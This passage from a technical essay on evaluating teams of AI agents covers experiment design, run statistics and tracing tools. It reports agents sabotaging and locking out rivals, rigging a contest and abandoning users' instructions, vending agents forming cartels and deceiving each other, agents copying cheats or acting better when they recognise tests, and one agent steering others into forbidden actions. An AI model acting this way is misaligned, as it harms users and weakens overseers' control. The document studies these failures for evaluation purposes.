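Here, too, a component test could have provided the data to predict the problem. A program that sends 30 requests a second sends 108,000 an hour, so twenty of them would reach 2.4 million in a little over an hour. But a component test that scored only completed jobs would probably show a success. The environment made the problem much worse because it had no request limit and no queue. A limit would have stopped the excess requests whatever the agents intended. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions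 and on the model's tendency to cooperate.

### Facts that only one agent holds

A hidden-profile task tests whether a group can use knowledge scattered among its members. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know three strengths of candidate A and one strength of candidate B, and each agent also knows one further strength of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore starts out knowing three strengths of A and two of B. If they pool what they know, B wins by five strengths to three.

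Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, in which groups of four agents discussed and voted on decisions about hiring, investment and property. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, and in 17% to 36% with the other models. Single agents given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would choose the better option in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%, so the weaker groups did no better than chance or only slightly better.

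The single-agent result shows that the agents could weigh the evidence once they had it, so the failure is emergent relative to that test. More specific component tests could locate the cause. An examiner could put one agent in a scripted discussion where three others favour A, and check whether it mentions the strength that only it knows. In a second script, another participant would mention such a strength, and the examiner would check whether the agent changes its vote. If a model passed both checks but still failed in a live group, that would suggest the problem lies in how the discussion unfolds, for example in a vote taken before everyone has contributed. Instructions to list facts before stating a preference could help, although Anthropic's figures don't show how much.

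Making agents more willing to believe one another could also make them easier to deceive. In a related experiment, Anthropic gave one agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar by comparing them. As the liar's rate rose, the accuracy of Mythos 5's route choices stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Agents that trust everyone do badly on this test. Since hidden-profile tests expose the opposite fault of dismissing any lone dissenter, it is sensible to run both tests after changing a prompt to fix either fault.

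### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The agents in the hidden-profile task had the same goal. Another Anthropic experiment, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use, gave agents goals that couldn't all be met. Anthropic instructed each of three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program on a shared machine, but in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each episode for four hours.

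All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own by locking the others out of the machine, repeatedly shutting down the others' programs, and disguising their own programs as someone else's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict was unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved.

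The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some, an agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace, so a score based on the final state would miss the attack. A truce can also leave users worse off than they know. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. The better truces included a request for a person to step in, which any of the three users would presumably have wanted.

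The experiment's setup and the agents themselves were both responsible for the conflict. The instructions guaranteed that at least two agents would fail, and the environment gave every agent enough control over the shared machine to shut out the others. But neither forced the agents to sabotage their rivals, and models behaved very differently under the same conditions, which shows that the agents' own tendencies matter. Anderson warns that more aggressive training could make models so eager to finish a task that small mistakes in instructions lead to conflict even between agents that are meant to cooperate.

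A component test could reproduce the start of the conflict by giving one agent the rewriting job and having a script undo its work every few minutes. The examiner would then see whether the agent investigates, asks for help or retaliates. The script can't apologise, escalate in response or propose a contest, so testing how the dispute develops requires live opponents.

### Collective failures in a company's own systems

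Economists and political scientists have long studied groups whose members each act sensibly but together produce a bad result. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) applies this work to teams of a few to thousands of agents. It covers five failures: overuse of a shared resource (the "tragedy of the commons"), the proliferation of rules, coordination failures, information cascades (agents follow the choices of those before them and disregard what they know themselves) and free riding (agents leave the effort to others).

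Several experiments already described fit these categories. The flooded job queue is a tragedy of the commons, and the eighteen identical branch names are a failure of coordination. In the hidden-profile groups, agents went along with an apparent consensus, which resembles a cascade. The shared token budget that Paliskara and colleagues studied is a less certain example of free riding. Many agents did nothing, but they may have been unsure whose turn it was rather than meaning to leave the work to others.

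Anthropic had observed four of the five failures in its own internal systems. Its researchers recreated failures under controlled conditions and tested whether changes to rules, procedures or incentives helped the agents cooperate. Unlike an invented scenario, a recreated failure is known to occur in real work, and the controlled version lets researchers change one rule at a time. Anthropic is optimistic that such changes can help with some of the problems, at least in the short run.

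The approach treats collective failure mainly as a fault of the environment. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues agree in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, arguing that individually aligned agents can still produce unsafe results when they share finite resources. The flooded queue supports this view, since a cap on requests would have prevented it. Vaid's results support it only partly, because hidden tests and a cleaner shared file might have prevented much of the copying, but Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy the cheats even without those protections.

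### What system cards test

Developers publish a system card with a major new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. Few of the tests involve groups of agents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has a section on multi-agent work in its capabilities chapter, covering web research, programming and different harnesses. The alignment assessment, which covers honesty, cooperation with misuse and the ability to evade safeguards, lists no separate test of a group.

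Anderson wrote in August 2026 that, apart from the basic capability tests in that card, Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card. This leaves out a test of multi-agent search in an earlier Anthropic card, but that test also measured capability. Anderson's broader point, that developers rarely report how their models behave towards other agents, is still right.

In the single-agent version of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is averaged over five runs. The agent deals with suppliers and customers but has no rivals, so this version can reveal lies to a supplier but not a price cartel. The Arena version adds competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5,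 GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms.

All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6-sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Suppose customers always choose the cheapest machine and divide equally between machines with the same price. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each earns a third of the 65-cent margin, or about 22 cents per bottle sold on the street. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent makes every sale and earns 64 cents per bottle. In a test that recorded only final prices, this might be scored as healthy competition, although it involved both an attempted cartel and a deception.

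The Arena scores agents mainly on money, which can reward the conduct that a safety test should catch. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model also invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds in its vending business, but rightly cautions that a simulation doesn't prove it would do so in a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, formed fewer cartels than earlier models and earned less in the Arena.

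Training seems to explain part of the difference. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the lying, cartels and threats of earlier Claude models to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and these behaviours disappeared in Opus 4.8 when the company removed that training. In other business simulations, though, Opus 4.8 still formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs, compared with 9 of 12 for Claude Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents much more in general. The gap could also be due to chance, since two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least this much in about one comparison in ten.

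## How many runs are needed, and what counts as one observation

Twelve runs per model were too few to show whether Claude Fable 5 forms more cartels than Claude Opus 4.8. The number of runs an examiner needs depends on how much results vary between runs and how small a difference matters. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses a common approximation of 16 × sd² / gap² runs per configuration, where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference the examiner wants to detect. With that many runs, the examiner will detect a real difference of that size about 80% of the time.

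For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, sd² equals p(1 − p), where p is how often it happens. In the cartel example, p is around 54% and the gap is 42 percentage points, so about 23 runs per model would have been enough. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. To show that a new prompt cuts the share of faulty booking pages from 10% to 5%, the examiner needs about 440 runs with each prompt.

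Most papers report a single pass through a benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses, at two settings each, and made ten passes through the same 500 software repair tasks with each combination. The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

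Making many comparisons at once further increases the number of runs needed. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, plans 40 or 100 runs per condition and makes 216 separate comparisons, so each one has to meet a much stricter standard of evidence. By a rough calculation, the smallest difference that 100 runs per condition can reliably detect is then about 32 points, compared with 20 points for a single comparison. Pooling the study's 18 pairs of models gives a more precise average but hides differences between the pairs.

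Repeating old requests can't replace testing new ones. If the examiner gives the team 12 clubs' requests ten times each, the 120 runs show how the team handles those 12 clubs, but they are still a sample of only 12 from all the clubs it might serve. In a report for NIST, the US standards institute, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish in the same way between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider set they represent. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents that analyse biological data, averages three runs of each task and then counts each task as one observation.

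### How much 256 agents in one run can tell

Agents in one run share a problem and a history, so their outcomes tend to be correlated. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a similar case in wireless network research, where a million data packets from one simulated run are a single experimental unit measured a million times. Treating them as a million independent observations is called pseudoreplication. The safe default is to summarise each run by one number, such as the share of agents that cheated, and calculate all statistics from those numbers.

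Assigning agents to teams at random doesn't make outcomes within a team independent if the agents read each other's work, because they then affect one another. In the simulations in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (2026), outcomes within randomly formed groups were uncorrelated as long as the members did not affect one another.

Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same run, m the number of agents per run, and s² the variance of each outcome. If the outcomes were independent, their average would have variance s²/m. When they are correlated, every pair of agents adds some shared variation, and the variance becomes s²/m × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The factor in brackets is called the design effect and comes from survey sampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to texts by the same author. Dividing the number of agents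 by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise average.

Vaid's 12 networks of 256 agents contained 3,072 agents in all. If r is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.1 = 26.5, and the 3,072 agents carry about as much information as 116 independent ones.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent agents |
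|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,072 |
| 0.01 | 3.55 | 865 |
| 0.1 | 26.5 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 128.5 | 24 |
| 1 | 256 | 12 |

Larger networks would hardly help. If r is 0.1, doubling each network to 512 agents raises the equivalent number from 116 to 118, while doubling the number of networks raises it to 232. An examiner can estimate r as the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between runs, though the estimate will be rough with only 12 runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes this measure for tests of agents.

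The correlation can be very high. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In 53 of 108 runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side, so asking all of them which side they favoured gave no more information than asking one. The same agents also worked alone for ten rounds, and their final views were less varied in the group run than in the solo run in 98 of the 108 comparisons. Fadel and colleagues rightly count runs here instead of agents, but each solo run was compared with three group runs, so the 108 comparisons are not fully independent. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

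### Comparisons between networks and within them

The design effect matters most when a whole network receives one condition. Vaid chose for each network whether an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other and whether the honest agents posted warnings. Cheating reached 34% in the randomly linked networks and 26% in the clustered ones. The published counts suggest that this comparison rests on two networks per side, each with 191 unscripted agents. If the agents were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, and the 8-point gap would look convincing. If r is 0.1, it is about 15 points. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect this difference.

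Warnings had a larger effect in the networks, 12% against 30%, but this result seems to be based on four networks per side. If r is 0.1, the gap is about two standard errors. That would normally be just significant, but Anglin shows that intervals for grouped data must also account for the small number of groups, and with eight networks the threshold is closer to two and a half standard errors. The networks alone would then not establish whether warnings reduce cheating. Vaid's smaller experiments, in which warnings also reduced cheating, are better evidence.

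Random assignment within a network keeps differences between networks from distorting a comparison. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each agent in a network sees a warning. Both groups then share the network's problem and history, so these cancel out when the examiner subtracts one group's cheating rate from the other's. But the agents still influence each other. When a warned agent stays honest, its neighbours have one less example of cheating to copy, so the measured difference may understate the effect of warning every agent.

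Most of Vaid's experiments also avoid this, because each agent worked in its own session with a planted file and never interacted with the other test agents. A typical condition had 84 agents, six for each of 14 problems, and Vaid compared conditions within each problem. The finding that one accepted cheat greatly increases cheating therefore doesn't depend on r in the networks, although 14 problems are a small sample of programming work.

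### What 120 clean runs establish

Suppose the booking-page team completes 120 independent runs without publishing anyone's phone number. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)¹²⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which here is 2.47%. A good approximation is 3/n, where n is the number of runs, which gives 2.5%. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that leaks never happen. Anglin finds the Wilson and exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals more accurate for rates close to 0 or 1.

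A leak rate of 2.5% would mean an average of 25 leaks in 1,000 deployments. The true rate may be much lower, but even a rare leak matters at that scale. A team that leaks once in 1,000 runs on average would have an 89% chance of passing the 120-run test and then a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 1,000 deployments. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a leak. A single leak in the 120 runs would raise the bound from 2.5% to about 3.9%.

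In 3/n, n is the number of independent runs. On one of Vaid's two network problems, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, which would put the upper bound at 0.1% if every submission were independent. But those submissions appear to come from only four networks. With no cheating in four networks, the upper bound on the chance that the next one contains some cheating is 53%. Similarly, if the booking-page team completes its 120 jobs in four long sequences without clearing its memory, the jobs can't be counted as 120 independent runs.

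Other industries require far lower failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the industrial standard would take 300,000 runs without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues add that such targets assume a known mix of demands and a clear definition of failure, and agents so far have neither. A bound from 120 tennis clubs is weak evidence about the failure rate on a hospital's booking page.

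Fault injection can sometimes put bounds on lower rates with a reasonable number of runs. Suppose a message goes missing in one job out of 200, and 120 runs with that message deleted show no leak. The upper bound on the leak rate is then 2.5% for jobs with the missing message, so leaks of this kind occur in at most 0.0125% of all jobs. This bound doesn't cover leaks that start in other ways.

### Sixteen out of 1,024 configurations

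All these numbers apply to one configuration. If the team grew to five roles (planner, designer, coder, tester and reviewer) and the developer could choose among four models for each, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 possible configurations, and running each one 120 times would take 122,880 runs. Two versions of every agent's prompt would multiply the number of configurations by 32.

Many failures probably require only two particular model choices, such as a coder that writes confident notes and a tester that accepts them. Each of the ten pairs of roles has 16 combinations of models, which makes 160 pairs of choices. One assignment covers ten of these pairs, so covering all of them takes at least 16 assignments. Sixteen are enough if the planner and designer go through all 16 combinations of their models and a fixed rule picks models for the other three roles so that no pair of choices occurs twice.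 With 120 runs per assignment, the total falls to 1,920 runs.

Each pair of choices occurs in only one of the 16 assignments, so every assignment needs enough runs of its own. If the credulous tester lets a bad page through in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

The 16 assignments cover only 160 of the 640 ways to choose particular models for three roles. A failure that needs one specific planner, coder and tester therefore has a three-in-four chance of being impossible to detect in the test. Covering all triples takes 64 assignments, or 7,680 runs. If the developer already knows which configuration will go into use, it is usually better to use the runs on that one and test again whenever a model changes.

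### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A team that succeeds in 70% of runs can look excellent or poor, depending on how the evaluator combines repeated runs. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is pᵏ. With p at 70% and five runs, pass@k is 99.8% and pass^k is 17%.

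Pass@k suits work where someone can pick out the good result and discard the rest, such as choosing among five drafts of a web page. Pass^k suits a team of agents that changes real bookings, because every failure affects someone's booking.

Because tasks differ in difficulty, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time are closer together than the formulas suggest. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, one of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task in each run, the last two figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

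An examiner can estimate both measures from one set of runs. For example, the team might succeed in 7 of 10 runs on a request. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. All three succeed in 35 of these, so pass^3 is 29%, and at least one succeeds in 119, so pass@3 is 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the agent has a 50% chance on every task. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, consistency stayed low even where accuracy had risen. The measure overstates consistency when each task is run only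 a few times. With five runs per task, as in the study, an agent with a 50% chance on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. The study tested only single agents and lists the reliability of multi-agent systems as future work.

### What repetition can't correct

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for a difference between configurations that the examiner overlooked. The choice of harness alone can change the result of a comparison. In Bjarnason and colleagues' minimal harness, Devstral-2 solved 64% of tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31%. In R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in, Devstral-2 solved 35% and DeepSWE-preview solved 34%. Testing every model in every harness reveals such effects, but using two harnesses doubles the number of runs. Reliably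 detecting whether a harness helps one model more than another takes twice as many runs per combination as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

Token budgets raise a similar problem, since a limit that suits a single agent may cut a team off halfway. The examiner can set several limits, record actual use at each, and see whether the ranking changes. Testing three limits requires three times as many runs as testing one. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, point out that multi-agent tests may already use more computation per run, which leaves money for fewer repetitions.

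The model can change during a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, for example after compressing it to save memory. It advises recording the model version, provider, code version and all settings. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. Examiners can also request a fixed version, as Vaid did, and alternate between configurations so that any change affects both. These steps take little effort, though a fixed version may no longer match the one in use by the time the test ends. Repeating a few reference runs at the end reliably reveals only large changes. With 20 runs before and 20 after, and a success rate near 50%, the change would have to be about 45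 percentage points.

Nobody can fully remove the randomness either. At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose its most probable next token, but rounding differences and how the provider groups requests still alter the output. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two such runs that were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different first commands, and only one run succeeded. Changing the temperature can also change the agent's ability. In the minimal harness, DeepSWE-preview scored 31% at its recommended temperature and 20% at 0. It is better to use the deployment's own settings, repeat the runs, and keep complete outputs so that others can check the analysis even if they can't reproduce the runs.

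Longer runs give failures more chances to occur. If a team has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each step, about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs will contain at least one. A team that takes more steps to finish a job can therefore look more dangerous than a faster team, even if it is at least as careful. Recording the step at which each failure first occurs lets evaluators compare teams fairly per step as well as per job, but they must still choose when to end a run, and will miss anything that happens later. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 independent times, for 30 simulated days each, because early chance events can send such a community in different directions.

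Agents that recognise a test may behave better than they would in deployment, and extra runs would then only measure the wrong behaviour more precisely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting every case in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In a team, one agent's remark could also alert the others, so the examiner has to search all the transcripts. Removing obvious clues, such as invented names or a payment service that accepts every card, takes careful design and may still leave subtler ones. A supervised pilot with real clubs has far fewer clues, but any failure would affect real members.

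## What to record: logs and traces across agents

An evaluator needs a record of what every agent did to find out why one run in 120 leaked a phone number, or whether any agent mentioned being tested. A transcript holds one agent's messages, written reasoning and actions, so the planner, coder and tester produce three transcripts that someone has to fit together. Engineers had the same problem with web services that call one another, and they now use the tools they built for those services on agents.

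### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

A log is a list of time-stamped entries, each describing one event, such as the coder saving a file. A metric is a number collected over time, such as tokens used per minute. A trace is the linked record of all the operations in one run, and each operation in it is a span. A span has a start time, an end time, an identifier, and the identifier of its parent, which is the span that started it.

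*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) includes sample log entries from a team of agents that handles refunds. In one entry, the refund service rejects the tool agent's request because the field for the reason code is missing. An entry from a third of a second earlier shows that the policy agent had supplied the reason under a different field name. Without that earlier entry, the mistake would look like the tool agent's. The entries share a trace identifier, so an engineer can pick them out from thousands of others and read them in order.

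The same identifiers make metrics more informative. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for logs, metrics and traces, gives an example in its guide *Context propagation*. A shop's product service answers 370 requests a second in an average of 300 milliseconds. The 330 requests from customers adding items to a cart average 130 milliseconds, while the 40 from the checkout average 1,703. The overall average hides the slow checkout requests, and engineers can separate the two groups only if each request carries information about what caused it.

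### How a trace identifier passes between agents

When one program calls another, it sends the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. The receiving program starts a new span with the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as the parent. Engineers call this context propagation, although "context" here does not mean the text a model works from. Web services usually send this information in a header called traceparent, which contains a version number, the trace identifier, the parent span's identifier and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording the trace.

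The table shows an invented trace of the booking-page team, run as a pipeline in which the harness starts each agent in turn. Each agent makes only one model call ("chat"). The operation names follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_workflow: booking page | 0–412 |
| 2 | 1 | invoke_agent: planner | 0–45 |
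| 3 | 2 | chat | 1–43 |
| 4 | 2 | execute_tool: write specification | 43–44 |
| 5 | 1 | invoke_agent: coder | 45–340 |
| 6 | 5 | execute_tool: read specification | 46–47 |
| 7 | 5 | chat | 47–335 |
| 8 | 5 | execute_tool: write program and note | 336–337 |
| 9 | 1 | invoke_agent: tester | 340–412 |
| 10 | 9 | execute_tool: read program and note | 341–342 |
| 11 | 9 | chat | 342–380 |
| 12 | 9 | execute_tool: run checks | 380–384 |

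The coder took most of the time, and the tester's checks lasted only four seconds. In a pipeline, the timestamps alone would almost be enough to reconstruct this. But if the planner had started four coders at once, their entries would be mixed together, and only the parent identifiers would show which model call belonged to which coder.

Each process must pass the identifiers on to the next one it starts. If the process that starts the tester doesn't, the tester's spans form a second, unrelated trace. This can easily happen when an agent runs a command, because the command may start a build tool that then starts the tests, and no web request is involved that could carry the identifiers in a header. The parent program can instead put them into environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from the one that started it. In September 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) was still asking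 for help to stabilise this method. GitLab's *W3C Trace Context (TRACEPARENT) Propagation to CI Jobs* reports that test jobs on its platform for storing and testing code receive no trace identifier, and that even a pipeline and the pipeline it starts appear as unrelated traces.

A trace often ends at the company's boundary too. If the coder buys a payment module from a stranger's agent, the stranger could send forged identifiers, and the club's own identifiers could reveal how its system works. OpenTelemetry therefore suggests ignoring identifiers from untrusted senders and keeping internal ones from outsiders. A developer who follows this advice sees the purchase as a single span that doesn't show what the seller's agent did.

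Messages that agents exchange through files or chat have no header for the identifiers. The harness can attach the identifiers to the message itself, but it should remove them before the receiving model gets the text. Otherwise, they become part of the model's input, and the model might copy an old identifier into a new message.

### What ordinary tracing leaves out

For an ordinary program, the name and duration of each call are often enough, because an engineer can read the code to see what the call did. With agents, the explanation is often in the text they read and wrote. Wang and colleagues describe an expense-processing agent that accepts a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity. It reads the receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and pays the claim. Every span completes successfully, so the trace looks normal.

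In their other example, a patient wants to move a medical appointment but keep the old one until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every call succeeds here too, but the trace shows that the cancellation came first. A program given the patient's requirement could detect this mistake from the spans alone, whereas detecting the wrongly classified tour requires the contents of the receipt.

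In the booking-page trace, span 11 might include the number of tokens the tester's model read, but not the coder's note that made the tester less careful. Recording every message once may not show what was in the model's context at that point, because many harnesses replace the older part of a long context with a summary. The evaluator therefore also needs a record of each replacement. The tester's written reasoning could contain the most direct clue, such as a remark that the coder has already checked everything, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to an action.

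Ordinary spans also miss most of what happens in an agent's memory. If the tester trusts the coder because of a note it saved thirty jobs ago, the cause is in a different trace. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that records of past work can become memory and influence later steps. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the memory and the environment at each step, which also lets an engineer restore an earlier state and resume from it. For coding agents, the version-control system Git does part of this by keeping successive revisions of the code, but it doesn't record which agent read a file, or changes that an agent overwrote before saving a revision.

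Traces also omit the authority under which an agent acts. Suppose only the planner may publish pages, and the coder sends it a message asking it to publish one. The trace shows that the planner published the page with a valid permission, but not that the request came from the coder, which had no such permission. Wang and colleagues list this as a security problem, since an attacker who controls one agent can use it to make the others perform forbidden actions. Detecting this would require recording who requested each action, whose permission the agent used, and what that permission covered.

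### Following the data instead of the calls

The tree for the booking-page trace omits the most important link, which is that the coder's note affected the tester. It lists the workflow as the tester's parent because the harness started both agents. The tree shows what started each agent, which can differ from whose output influenced it. A reader can guess the missing link in a pipeline of three agents, but guessing fails when dozens of agents share a folder.

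The harness can fix part of this by recording which data each step read and wrote, including the version. The version can be a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which changes whenever the contents change. If span 8 wrote the note with fingerprint 7c1 and span 10 read a note with the same fingerprint, a program can link the coder's step to the tester's. This record of where data came from and where it went is called data lineage. It can also link steps in different traces. If the coder writes "simultaneous bookings are allowed" into its memory during one club's job and the planner reads that note during another's, the two jobs have different trace identifiers, but the note's fingerprint is the same in both and connects them.

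Pilditch and colleagues tried a simpler version of this on a long run in which one agent delegated work on a machine-learning paper to many others. Each time a session (a separately logged conversation or task) read a shared file, their program matched that read to the latest earlier write by a different session. It found 922 such connections among 131 sessions, 346 of them between two delegated agents. Two-thirds involved the folder with the manuscript. In one case, an agent received instructions to fix five major and four minor problems, then opened a review of the paper, so a reader could follow the criticism from the reviewer to the agent revising the paper.

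The harness had not recorded file versions or what each read returned, and the program missed some shell commands and direct messages. If a missed command had overwritten a file between the recorded write and the read, the program would have identified the wrong writer. Fingerprints of the contents written and read would have exposed the mismatch.

Pilditch and colleagues stress that even a perfect lineage shows only that an agent accessed something. The tester may have opened the note and ignored it, so measuring the note's effect still requires a component test with and without the note. Agents can also influence each other without using file contents. The agents in the attack on Hugging Face communicated through filenames, so a recorder that logged only file contents would have missed their messages. Two agents that slow each other down on one machine may share no data, and only metrics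 such as processor load would reveal the connection.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If every harness used its own names for these records, an evaluator would have to translate them before comparing two systems or joining two agents' spans. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI now define common names for starting a workflow, invoking an agent, calling a model, running a tool and retrieving documents. They also specify which details software should attach to a span. The main ones for invoking an agent are as follows.

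| Requirement | Details on the span |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, model provider |
| Required under stated conditions, such as availability | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model; type of error |
| Recommended | Token counts, temperature, reason the model stopped |
| Only if the developer opts in | Input and output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |

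Message contents are optional, so a trace of the booking-page team can follow the conventions fully and still leave out the coder's note. The conventions list an identifier for an agent's source of background data, but not the version of a file the agent read or the permission it used. Developers who want a record of lineage or delegated authority have to add it themselves.

The conventions still have the status "Development", so names and requirements can change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. The software company TrueFoundry noted that this repository had no official release as of August 21, and Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention none. Software that supported an older version is supposed to keep using it by default, so two up-to-date libraries can describe the same model call differently.

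Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, compared how closely various libraries follow the conventions. Two replaced the standard names with their own, and one sent numbers as text. Another recorded tool calls as details on the parent span instead of giving them their own spans. If the coder's library did this, spans 6 and 8 would disappear from the booking-page tree, and a search for file writes would find none. Mismatched names can also cause errors that are easy to miss. If a dashboard queries the wrong name, it can show a token count of zero without an error message, even when the agents used tokens.

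Groves works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and acknowledges that the ranking of libraries is personal. But anyone can check the specific mismatches, and Groves also found several frameworks that follow the recent conventions closely. The advice to inspect the raw spans from a trial run before trusting a claim of compatibility is sound.

### AgentTrace's three kinds of record

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, February 2026) proposes software that records more of what ordinary tracing omits. The software wraps an agent's functions without changing its code and produces three kinds of record. Operational records cover the agent's function calls, including their start and end times and a summary of each result. Cognitive records contain prompts, model outputs and any plans or written reasoning the software can extract. Contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems,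 such as web requests, database queries and file access.

Every record has its own identifier, a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier. An evaluator could use these to line up three of the tester's records: a contextual record of reading the note, a cognitive record containing the sentence "the coder has already checked this", and an operational record of a check that lasted four seconds. Together, these records would suggest a cause that none of them shows alone.

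The cognitive records depend on the model's output format. The software looks for markers, such as tags around a passage of reasoning, and if it finds none, it returns the output without creating a separate record of reasoning. The model may therefore have written out its reasoning even when there is no record of it. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low, but they don't report measuring it or testing whether the records help people find failures. Wang and colleagues tested tools for detecting and repairing agents' mistakes, but all four of their setups used the same monitoring, so they could not estimate how much the records themselves contributed.

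### The observability envelope

Recording more data helps only if someone can interpret it. In October 2026, Pilditch and colleagues introduced the term "observability envelope" for the range of things an evaluator can reliably see or infer about an agent, including its capabilities, reliability, failure modes and tendencies. The envelope depends on the transcript, the harness, the methods of analysis and the people interpreting the evidence. Two evaluators with identical logs can therefore have different envelopes, for example if only one knows how the harness shortens contexts.

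Long agent runs are hard to evaluate for four reasons. A final score doesn't show abandoned strategies, recoveries or attempts to cheat. Experts don't have enough time to review long transcripts, especially when an event and its explanation are far apart. Long runs are too expensive to repeat often, and it is hard to tell whether the model or its setup caused a result.

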